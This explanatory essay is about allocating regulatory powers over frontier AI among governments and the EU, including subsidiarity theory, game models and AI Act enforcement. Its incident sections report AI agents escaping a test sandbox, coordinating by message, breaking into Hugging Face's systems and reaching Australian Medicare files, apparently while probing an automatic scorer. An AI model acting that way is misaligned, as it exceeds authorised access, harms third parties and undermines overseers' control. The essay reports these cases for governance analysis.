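# Dividing power over frontier AI between national, regional and global authorities

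## What does it mean to allocate power over frontier AI between levels of government?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's models can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, but the models affect every country. Allocating power over frontier AI means deciding which public authorities may write rules for those companies, inspect their work, punish breaches and make them stop. Those authorities might be provinces, national governments, regional unions of countries such as the European Union (EU), or a worldwide organisation.

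Governments have faced the same question over rivers, banks, medicines and nuclear material, so most of the vocabulary is older than AI. The main reason for setting AI rules at a higher level is spillover, a benefit or harm that one jurisdiction's decision causes in another. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for rules above the state. First, the effects of AI cross borders, so a country with lax rules may gain an edge and lead its neighbours to loosen theirs. Second, the developers are multinational firms that can operate under several legal systems at once. The opposing principle is subsidiarity, under which a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

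### Competence

A competence is an authority's legal power to act on a subject, which is distinct from the ability to do so. A ministry can have the competence to test an AI model but no staff who know how, while a university laboratory can have the expertise without the legal power. When the EU's powers over the largest models took effect in August 2026, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

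An exclusive competence belongs to only one level of government. Under a shared (or concurrent) competence, both levels may legislate, and a further rule determines which one gives way. *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* describes how Canada's Constitution Act of 1867 lists subjects for the federal parliament only, subjects for the provinces only, and a few for both. In Germany's concurrent fields, the regional states, the Länder, may legislate only until the federation does. Similarly, once the EU has validly acted in an area of shared competence, its member states can no longer regulate the point on their own.

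No constitution can list every subject, so each also needs a rule for those it leaves out. In Germany and Switzerland, powers that the constitution does not give to the federal government belong to the Länder and the cantons, whereas Canada's federal parliament may legislate on unlisted matters for the "peace, order and good government" of the country. These rules matter for AI because the older constitutions do not mention it. A legislature that wants to regulate AI must either rely on the rule for unlisted subjects or treat AI as part of a listed subject such as trade, and a court may later disagree that it belongs there.

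When two levels of government both have rules, the higher one may set a floor, which lets lower levels keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter rules. When federal law displaces state law in the United States, lawyers call it preemption.

### Federations, confederations and unitary states

In a federation, a constitution divides powers between the central and regional governments, and neither level can take the other's powers by ordinary statute. Both levels make laws that bind people and companies directly. The United States, Germany, Canada and Switzerland are federations (Switzerland has been one since 1848, though it keeps "confederation" in its official name).

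A confederation is looser than a federation. Its members remain sovereign and act through a common body, which usually has to work through their governments. The United States was a confederation from 1781 to 1789, when Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay. In a unitary state, the national legislature holds all legislative power, and can delegate some of it to regions and take it back. China is a unitary state, and the United Kingdom is too in law, although Scotland and Wales have their own parliaments.

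The EU fits none of these types well. Its laws bind companies directly and often pass by majority vote, as in a federation. But it is founded on treaties, its members can leave, and they keep their own armies and police.

One level of government can make a rule and another can carry it out. Germany's states administer most federal statutes, and national authorities apply most EU law. The US federal government more often uses its own officials to carry out its laws. A single statute can mix the two methods. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

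### Seven powers that can be separated

"Governing frontier AI" sounds like one job. It consists of at least seven, and an authority can hold any of them without the rest.

- Setting rules: deciding what developers must do, for example publish a safety plan or guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy.
- Demanding information: imposing a standing duty to report certain events, or sending a company a particular question with a deadline and a penalty for a false answer.
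- Testing models: running the authority's own evaluations. This takes access to the model, computing power and staff who can tell a good test from a bad one.
- Investigating incidents: reconstructing what happened after something has gone wrong. An investigator chooses what to look at, which someone who reads a company's written answers cannot do.
- Fining: imposing a financial penalty for a breach, subject to appeal in court.
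- Ordering a withdrawal or a pause: taking a model off the market, or halting its training or its use inside the company.
- Responding to an emergency: acting within hours and on incomplete facts, for instance by cutting a system's network access or warning likely victims.

Any jurisdiction with a large market can order a model withdrawn from sale on its own territory. Pausing a training run requires authority over the company or the data center, and the government of the country where they are located usually holds that authority.

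Medicines regulation shows how far governments can divide these powers. For many drugs sold in the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence, the European Commission grants the licence, and national inspectors visit the factories. The arrangement works because each body passes its findings to the next. Powers over AI also depend on one another. An authority that can fine companies but cannot demand documents will mostly punish violations that companies admit to, and an emergency power is of little use to an office that is not promptly told of emergencies.

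### Delegation, pooling and who sits on the body

States can hand a power upward in two ways, delegation and pooling. Delegation gives the power to a body that can act without each member's consent. The European Central Bank, for example, sets interest rates for the euro area without needing approval from finance ministers. Pooling means deciding jointly by a vote that can bind even members that voted against. EU governments do this when they adopt a law by qualified majority, which usually requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. An organisation that decides only by unanimity does neither, since every member keeps a veto. Governments can also combine the two by pooling the power to write a rule and delegating the power to enforce it.

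Higher bodies also differ in who their members are. The members of an intergovernmental body are governments, or appointees who answer to them. An expert body is made up of specialists whom governments appoint for their knowledge and who usually have some protection from instructions. Voters in several countries choose the members of an elected body above the state, and the best-known example is the European Parliament, directly elected since 1979. A government that is content with an expert body such as the European Central Bank may strongly object to giving the European Parliament more to do, even though both stand above the member states.

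Democracies routinely delegate power to unelected experts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper about whether an AI system could itself hold public authority, argues that delegation to central banks, constitutional courts, regulatory agencies and international organisations works because whoever gave the power can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. Monitoring is the hard part for frontier AI, even when the delegates are human, because a parliament that cannot follow an evaluation report will struggle to tell whether its testing agency is doing well.

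Rost also uses a distinction by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks between two kinds of jurisdiction. General-purpose jurisdictions, such as states or provinces, are nested at a few levels, while single-task jurisdictions may overlap with any others. A global agency for frontier AI would be a single-task jurisdiction, and its founders would have to specify the limits of that task in writing.

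Many international bodies that deal with AI have none of the powers listed above. They produce soft law, such as guidelines, principles and recommendations, rather than hard law, such as statutes and treaties, so counts of their activity can be misleading. Tallberg and colleagues cited a Council of Europe inventory that listed 166 AI initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. The international initiatives they named included the OECD's principles and a UNESCO recommendation, neither of which can compel a company to do anything, and the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft and is now a law with fines.

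### Training compute as a legal line

A law on frontier AI must also define which models it covers. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The factor of six arises because each token costs roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the line in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model above 10^25 is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category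 for the most capable models. California's frontier AI law of 2025 draws its line at 10^26.

The figure is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so duties can start before anyone knows what the model can do. Small firms escape those duties because they cannot afford runs of that size. An inspector can roughly check the figure against the chips and electricity a company used. It also means the same thing in every country, which helps different levels of government agree on which developers are covered.

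Training compute is only a proxy for danger. Better methods yield more capability from the same number of operations, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it works on a task, and a model that reasons for longer can often do more. A threshold also doesn't settle whether the duties begin during training, when the company first uses the model internally, or only on release.

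### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

One incident raises most of these questions at once. In July 2026, AI agents (models that can use tools to act on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report in August. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from each other and from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. From 8 July agents used a flaw in an internal software store to reach the internet, where they found exposed passwords and access keys belonging to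 Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, without instructions from any human to do so, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

One warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI took the compromised store offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

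The outside investigators came by invitation, not with a power to demand the facts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it marks. The investigation did not cover the company's earlier incidents in training or its handling of the affair. METR also says it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from making such invitations in future.

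Even so, the visit changed the account of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) had at first described it as an attempt to obtain test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. A public investigator with legal powers would not have needed an invitation or an agreed scope. Several authorities did ask questions. European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to the company in September. Anyone could ask OpenAI for information, but the law determines which of these authorities could require it to answer.

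A halt is harder still. OpenAI itself made every decision to stop or carry on from June to the end of July. It also chose the later steps listed in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which include locking away the research model and delaying training runs. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and was over by 16 July, when the public first learned of it, so even a government with full authority to order a stop would have needed to hear about the alerts of May or June. Training compute would also have been an incomplete guide to the danger, because OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort drove most of the incident, and that reasoning uses compute after training.

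Two authorities had moved toward penalties by early December. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, seeking an injunction and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has yet tested the allegations. The European Commission was planning formal proceedings that could end in a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but its spokesperson would confirm only requests for information. The AI Act has exemptions for research, so whether it covers a model that never left the laboratory may matter a good deal. California's complaint also cites alleged incidents involving Australian government websites. Like most countries, Australia is exposed to a model that a foreign company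 built and tested under foreign law.

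## How can one decide which level should hold a power?

If an authority above the United States and China had a say over frontier AI developers, Australia and most other countries would gain much more than those two, which host the leading developers. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have developed tests for assigning powers, and these tests do not depend on which country is making the claim. They designed the tests for older subjects such as pollution, schools and trade, but one can apply them to each power over AI separately.

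### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity began as a principle about society at large. Pope Pius XI wrote in 1931 that a higher association should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. European governments later made the idea law, first for environmental policy in 1987 and then, in the Maastricht Treaty, for every area not reserved for the European level. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), the EU may now act in those areas only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, whether centrally, regionally or locally, and the EU can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

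*The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties* splits this rule into a national insufficiency test and a comparative efficiency test, and a proposal has to pass both. It fails the first if the states could manage adequately, even if the EU has more expertise, and it fails the second if the EU would be as unsuccessful as the states.

Lawyers disagree about how many states must be unable to act before a power moves up a level. If all of them must be, the power to test frontier models would probably stay national, since a large country could pay for a competent testing laboratory. If one is enough, the power moves up, since the smallest countries could not afford such a laboratory. The wording of a law's aim can also decide in advance whether it passes this insufficiency test. The EU once proposed a law on the presumption of innocence whose stated aim was common minimum rules. A single state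 without those rules would defeat that aim, so the proposal passed almost automatically. A law that aims at "uniform rules for AI models" would pass just as easily, whereas one that aims at "fewer people harmed by AI models" would need evidence that states could not achieve this alone.

German courts have tried to enforce a subsidiarity test. Germany's constitution once let the federation legislate on shared subjects whenever uniform living conditions required it, but judges found that they could not apply this condition because parliament could draft any law to meet it. Since 1994 the federation has had to show that a federal law is necessary, and the Constitutional Court has found several laws incompatible with this requirement, including one on junior professors. The test restrained the federation for about a decade, until a constitutional amendment in 2006 restricted it to a limited number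 of subjects.

In EU law, subsidiarity governs only how the EU uses a power it already has. At the global level, where no body yet shares such a power over AI companies with governments, subsidiarity is a political argument that no court enforces.

The philosopher Andreas Follesdal, whose work Rost summarises, finds two separate ideas in subsidiarity. One is that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. The other is self-determination, the idea that communities have reason to govern the matters that mainly affect them, even where a higher body would do the job better. Evidence about spillovers can counter the argument from effectiveness, but not the argument of a country that wants its own rules for AI in its schools or courts and accepts that they may work less well. But self-determination gives a host country a weaker claim over a training run whose risks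 fall largely on foreigners, because those foreigners also have a claim to govern what affects them.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

In 1972, the American economist Wallace Oates published the economic counterpart of subsidiarity, a theorem that Ponce-Rodríguez, Hankla and colleagues quote in full in *Rethinking the Political Economy of Decentralization*. The theorem assumes that providing a public service centrally saves no money and that what one jurisdiction provides does not affect another. Under those conditions, people are at least as well off, and typically better off, when each jurisdiction has the level of service that suits it than when all have the same level.

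If all districts start at the same level, any district that would prefer more or less can switch without raising anyone's costs or hurting its neighbours, so the switch can only increase total welfare.

Neither condition holds for frontier AI. Central provision brings savings, because one team with enough computing power can test a model once on behalf of many countries. Poor testing in one country can also lead to damage in another. The theorem is still useful because it identifies what a supporter of central control has to show, namely that the spillovers or savings outweigh the drawbacks of treating different places alike.

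That drawback arises only if the central government treats all districts alike. A perfectly informed central government could give each district its own level of service and allow for spillovers, so decentralisation would have no advantage. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gives two reasons why this rarely happens. Central officials do not know what people in each place want, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to offer more in one area than in another. As a rough guideline, he recommends using the lowest level of government whose territory contains both the benefits and the costs of a service.

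A spillover is therefore not always a reason to give a power to the highest level of government. Shani and Reingewertz, in *On the optimal allocation of responsibilities among national and subnational governments*, model three tiers and find that a regional government can deal with spillovers between towns without the national government. The EU can be such a middle tier for products sold across its single market. It is less suited to dealing with accidents inside a laboratory in California, which is outside its territory.

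Larger spillovers can even weaken the case for centralisation. According to *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), a working paper from the CESifo research network, this can happen where separate governments spend more on a public service than a central one would. Residents then benefit more from their neighbours' higher spending as the spillover grows. Something similar could happen with AI if a world body could agree only on weak rules and barred countries from setting stricter ones. Countries that now benefit from the stricter rules of others would lose that protection.

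Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a way to manage spillovers without moving the power to a higher level. In their model, elected local governments serve the wider population well when national party leaders control who may run for local office, because those leaders want votes everywhere. Data on education and health services in 135 countries over 30 years supported the prediction. Federations can use this remedy, but it would not work between the United States and China, because no party leader chooses candidates in both countries.

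### Two states and one rule

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. States A and B each choose a strictness, s, for their rules on AI developers. The payoff to state i, when the other state is j, is

W_i = −(s_i − t_i)² + e × s_j

The strictness t_i is what state i would choose if it considered only effects at home, and the squared term is its loss from departing from that choice. The spillover e is how much each state benefits from one extra unit of strictness in the other. Let t_A = 2, t_B = 6 and e = 6.

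| Arrangement | Strictness of A | Strictness of B | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 2 | 6 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| One uniform rule | 7 | 7 | 17 | 41 | 58 |
| A floor of 5 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| Coordinated but different rules | 5 | 9 | 45 | 21 | 66 |

When each state acts alone, it picks its own t, because its strictness does not change what it receives from the other. A gets 6 × 6 = 36 and B gets 6 × 2 = 12. Both ignore how stricter rules would benefit the other state.

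A central authority that had to set one number for both, and wanted the highest total payoff, would choose 7. A's payoff would be −25 + 42 = 17 and B's −1 + 42 = 41. The total would rise by 10, but A would lose 19 and so would refuse. No other single number would win A over, because even the best one for A, which is 5, gives it 21, compared with the 36 it gets alone.

Both states are better off if they coordinate but set different rules. Each goes 3 units (half of e) beyond its own preference, A to 5 and B to 9. A then gets −9 + 54 = 45 and B gets −9 + 30 = 21, so each gains 9.

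The general condition follows from the same algebra. Let d be the gap between t_A and t_B. A move from separate action to the best uniform rule changes the total by

(e² − d²) / 2

This is positive only when e exceeds d. In the example, the gap d is 4 and the gain is (36 − 16) / 2 = 10. If e were 3, the best uniform rule would lower the total by 3.5. Coordinated but different rules always add e² / 2, which is 18 here, so uniformity reduces the gain by d² / 2, or 8. The formula shows Oates's trade-off between spillovers, which favour joint action, and differences in preference, which count against a single rule.

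Raising the total is also much easier than getting consent. A would gain from the uniform rule only if e were more than about 4.2 times the gap, or roughly 17 in this case. The floor has the same defect because B already exceeds it, so only A has to move, and A ends up 9 worse off than it would be alone.

Each state could still gain by cheating on the arrangement that benefits both. Once B has gone to 9, A could go back to 2 and collect 54 instead of 45. B could go back to 6 and collect 30 instead of 21. Each state will want proof that the other is complying, so the example makes a stronger case for a shared power to inspect than for a shared power to write one rule for everybody.

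### When safety depends on the laxest state

In the example, stricter rules in one country always help the other, but some dangers work differently. Once a developer anywhere publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people everywhere can copy them, so strict rules in nine countries achieve little if a tenth country allows publication. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Replacing the spillover term with e × min(s_A, s_B) models this problem, because both states then benefit only from the lower of the two levels.

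A now has its own reason to be stricter, because its lax rules endanger A as well as B. Acting alone, A goes to 5 while B stays at 6, and the payoffs are 21 for A and 30 for B, a total of 51. Different rules no longer have an advantage, because if B went to 9 while A stayed at 5, B would lose 9 and be no safer. The highest total now comes from the uniform rule of 7, which gives 17 to A and 41 to B. Compared with acting alone, A loses 4 and B gains 11, so both would be better off if B gave A money or technical help worth between 4 and 11.

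A uniform standard gives the highest total only when the spillover, e, is larger than the gap between the two states' preferences. When the spillover is smaller, the total is highest if the laxer state's standard rises part of the way toward the stricter state's, which stays the same.

The case for a worldwide rule is strongest for weakest-link dangers, where the laxest country determines everyone's safety. If two countries agree to be strict, a third with lax rules cancels the benefit. Two countries can still gain from a deal that the rest of the world ignores when each country's strictness adds to the others' safety. Stolen or published model weights come close to being a weakest-link danger. An AI agent escaping from a badly run test does not, because better testing in one country prevents some escapes whatever other countries do.

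### Four factors and nine policy areas

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, turned considerations like these into a framework for AI. They used four factors that give states a reason to govern an issue internationally:

- cross-border externalities, another name for spillovers;
- regulatory arbitrage, where firms move to avoid strict rules;
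- uneven governance capacity, where some governments lack the staff or equipment to regulate well;
- interoperability, the need for national rules and technical systems to work together.

They applied the factors to nine policy areas. Five showed strong benefits from internationalisation: oversight of the firms that rent out computing power, content provenance (ways to show where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk-management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the provenance of training data, chip distribution, and bias reduction. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the report's partner organisations, the Centre for Future Generations, recommends national governance or lighter internationalisation for those four.

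The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, sorted the issues differently in tentative lists from 2024. ITU's *AI Governance Day* puts data privacy and cross-border data flows among the subjects that countries might regulate internationally, and consumer protection and most sector-specific uses among the national ones. It places technical standards on both the international list and a list of hybrids. A broad label like "data privacy" can hide two different questions, because a hospital's duties to its patients look local while a company's transfer of their records abroad looks international.

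All four factors are reasons to move an issue to a higher level of authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same four problems but adds the drawbacks of coordination: less national sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments, long negotiations between countries with different values, and less freedom to fit rules to local institutions. An issue can therefore score highly on all four factors and still belong at national level, if governments disagree enough about it.

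The factors also call for different remedies. Regulatory arbitrage is the usual argument for common minimum rules. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between legal systems, models it as a game in three steps. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or try to escape the rules, and the government then either accepts some evasion or extends its rules across borders. Governments might be able to prevent evasion by overseeing computing power. As ITU notes, large data centers are easy to detect and measure, so the companies that run them could keep records, check on customers and cut off those who break rules. Because those companies could also move to laxer countries, overseeing them works better when governments cooperate. This method misses small models that run on ordinary hardware.

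It is uncertain how often companies actually move, and how far governments weaken their rules to keep them. Oates reviewed studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the US states. None found that states cut spending on pollution control or that the environment got worse, and there were some signs of a race to the top. In a simulation of regions competing for investment, the typical loss was about three cents per dollar of tax revenue. Oates concluded that harmonisation must be justified case by case. However, his evidence comes from factories and taxes, and an AI company can sell in a country without building anything there. But it cannot quickly move a large data center or its research staff.

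Interoperability needs much less authority. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points out that one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, so the company has to repeat its assessments. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards, draws on this work and proposes a shared, machine-readable way to describe risks that would leave national laws as they are. Each country could then read the same file and reach its own decision. However, large companies may shape such standards, and smaller firms, or those from poorer countries, may find them too expensive to follow.

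Differences in governments' capacity are also a reason to offer help before issuing orders. A government without evaluators gains more from access to another country's test results than from an international order to run tests it cannot perform.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This is a clear case of spillover, because an American company was responsible for the agent's safeguards and an Australian public body held the files.

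Australia can secure its own servers, inform the people affected and apply its privacy and computer crime laws. It cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in California to read an agent's logs, or change how the company supervises its agents. American authorities are better placed to do so, but they answer to voters who lose little when someone exposes an Australian file.

Australia has no frontier developer whose strictness matters much to Americans, so the two-state model needs one change to fit this case. If the host country raises its strictness from 2 to 5, it loses 9 and the exposed country gains 18, so the change is worth making. But the exposed country has no stricter rules of its own to offer in return, so it would have to offer something else, such as money, market access or cooperation on security.

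Australia and the United States could agree between themselves on prompt notice and access to evidence, so one incident between two countries does not show that the world needs a global agency. But if twenty countries each wanted such an agreement with every other, they would need 190 agreements, and countries with little to offer a host country might never get one. A single agreement on how companies and governments report incidents would cover every pair.

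### One centre or many

Hooghe and Marks distinguish general-purpose jurisdictions (Type I) from single-task ones (Type II), and this distinction gives governments more options than choosing one level for every power over AI. When governments give power over AI to a Type I jurisdiction, such as a federation, it tends to receive rule-making, inspections and penalties together. With Type II bodies, governments can assign model testing to one organisation and incident reports to another, each with its own members. This flexibility leads to boundary disputes, so Rost wants a Type II body to have limits that a court could apply. Without them, a testing agency might start to set rules through the tests it chooses, even though no government had decided that it should.

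Polycentric governance goes further in the same direction. It has many centres of decision, none in full control of the others. Its most prominent advocate was Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for her work on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation. Rost lists the advantages its supporters claim: a variety of institutions, backups when one fails, and room to experiment. A single higher authority would reduce all three.

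Experiments are valuable where nobody yet knows which rules work, as is the case for much AI regulation. Supporters of US state laws make this argument, and many countries are already trying different approaches. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared how jurisdictions outside the leading group handle systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and monitoring, and serious incident reporting. It found that they had converged on these subjects and diverged on nearly everything else, including how binding the rules are.

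Regulators learn little from differences between national rules unless they have comparable records. Without these, they cannot tell whether one country had fewer incidents because its rules were better or because its companies reported less. A common definition of an incident would therefore make national experiments more informative, and it would not require common penalties or safety rules. The experiments must also be limited to those whose failure would not gravely harm other countries. Neighbours can learn safely from a lax rule that fails if the damage stays within the country that adopted it, but not if the failure lets a dangerous model spread everywhere. Polycentric governance works least well against such weakest-link dangers, where one country's failure exposes all the others.

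Under central control, one mistake applies everywhere. A world authority that chose a poor test for dangerous capabilities would give every member the same false reassurance. Several institutes using different methods would be more likely to notice the flaw. They would also cost more, and companies would have to show the same model to more people, which increases the risk of leaks.

Governments that prefer to act internationally still have to choose between one institution and several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from the history of other international regimes. A central organisation can save effort, gather political power, coordinate policy and stop states from taking each dispute to whichever body suits them best. But it may be slow and hard to reform. It also has to choose between broad membership and strict requirements,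 because a demanding treaty may lose the countries that matter most. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that getting locked into a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

AI governance is currently fragmented. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* describes a landscape that includes the G7, EU legislation, a network of national safety institutes, standards organisations, the Council of Europe and the United Nations. Newer proposals also borrow from several models at once. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) pairs each cross-border problem with an existing arrangement. It models shared risk categories on the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for rating nuclear events, and joint investigations and evidence exchange on the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty. A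 common risk scale needs technical agreement and wide membership, while joint investigations need police and courts that trust one another. More countries could agree on a scale than would let foreign investigators see a company's files, so a single institution for both jobs would either exclude many countries from the scale or weaken the investigations.

### Matching powers to levels

The tests make it fairly clear which level should hold some powers. Fines need courts and enforceable judgments, which countries and the EU already have, so a world body would add little. A government can take a model off its own market without help. In an emergency, the authority closest to the affected systems can usually act fastest, though it depends on others for warnings. The case for sharing is strongest for testing, because good evaluators are scarce and a result from one country is useful in the others.

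The authority that can force a company to disclose information may not be in the country that most needs it. A practical solution is for national or regional authorities to demand the information and pass on what they learn, within limits that protect secrets.

It remains unclear which level should make the rules, because the benefit of a common minimum standard depends on how much countries disagree and on how large the spillovers between them are, which nobody has measured. The power to investigate is also hard to assign, because the host country has the best access to the evidence but may want to protect its own company. Letting the affected countries take part would reduce that conflict of interest, but the host would have to allow it.

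A pause in training is the hardest case. The host government can enforce one, but it would bear most of the commercial loss, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. The power would belong at a higher level if spillovers were the only test. The comparative efficiency test favours leaving it with the host government for now, because no international body has the staff to judge when a pause is necessary or the means to enforce one. The table has separate rows for withdrawal from sale and a pause because the tests lead to different levels, and a question mark shows a doubtful case.

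| Power | Level the tests favour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules (?) | International floor for dangers that cross borders; national or regional rules for the rest | Spillovers and arbitrage, against differences in preference |
| Demanding information | National or regional, with a common format and a duty to share | Legal power over the company is local; the need to know is wider |
| Testing models | Shared methods, with a few well-equipped institutes serving many countries | Savings from scale and uneven capacity |
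| Investigating incidents (?) | Host country, with a right for affected countries to take part | The evidence is in one country and the harm in another |
| Fining | National or regional | Courts already exist at these levels |
| Ordering withdrawal from sale | National or regional | Each authority controls its own market |
| Ordering a pause in training (?) | Host country at present; international if the danger is worldwide | Very large spillovers, but no capable higher body |
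| Responding to an emergency | National, with an international alert system | Speed, and warnings that must cross borders |

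## How is power over frontier AI divided between the EU and its member states?

In the EU, a central authority supervises the most capable AI models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with them. The AI Act of 2024 created this division, and an amending law of July 2026 moved some of the national authorities' work to the EU. Both laws are regulations, the type of EU law that binds companies directly in all 27 member states.

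### How a power over trade reaches safety

The EU has no general competence over technology or public safety. Each of its laws needs a basis in the treaties, and the AI Act has two, both in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market works. Article 16 lets it make rules about personal data. It is the basis for only a few parts of the Act, mainly limits on police use of facial recognition and similar tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites only Article 114.

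The EU regulates AI safety through its power to remove barriers to trade between member states. If Germany and France required different safety tests for AI models, a company would have to pass both to sell the same product in both countries. A common rule removes that obstacle, but it has to set some level of safety, and Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high one. The EU has regulated toys and machinery on the same reasoning for decades.

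The EU's Court of Justice has limited the EU's power to pass laws on the grounds that they help trade between member states. In 2000 it annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising, partly because some of the ban, such as the part covering advertising on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, did nothing to help that trade. It also held that public health may be a decisive factor in a law that does remove real obstacles to trade. An EU law on AI safety therefore has a firm legal basis where it governs products that companies sell across borders, but a weaker one where it governs something that nobody sells.

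This explains why most duties under the Act begin when a company puts a product on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are established, including American developers with no European office. The EU has less power over a model used only in a company's own laboratory, such as the research model behind much of the Hugging Face intrusion.

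Laws based on Article 114 also tend to limit how strict national rules can be. If each member state could add its own tests, differences between them would again obstruct trade, so the Act bars national restrictions on AI products unless it expressly permits them. It permits stricter national protection for workers, and it leaves national security to the member states.

Member governments pooled their power to write these rules, since the Council, where they sit, can adopt a law under Article 114 by qualified majority if the European Parliament agrees. They delegated enforcement against model developers to the Commission.

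### The Commission's powers over models

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act when they need help with their own tasks, but they cannot act against a model's provider themselves.

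Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and answer questions. Complaints from firms that build on a model, or a warning from independent experts, may prompt such a request. A company that refuses risks a fine for the refusal alone (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

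If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. METR had no such rights when it investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

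The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but it first has to consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may leave fewer experts to choose from, since many people who can test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that build them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.

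Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give it access to the case file while protecting other firms' secrets. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

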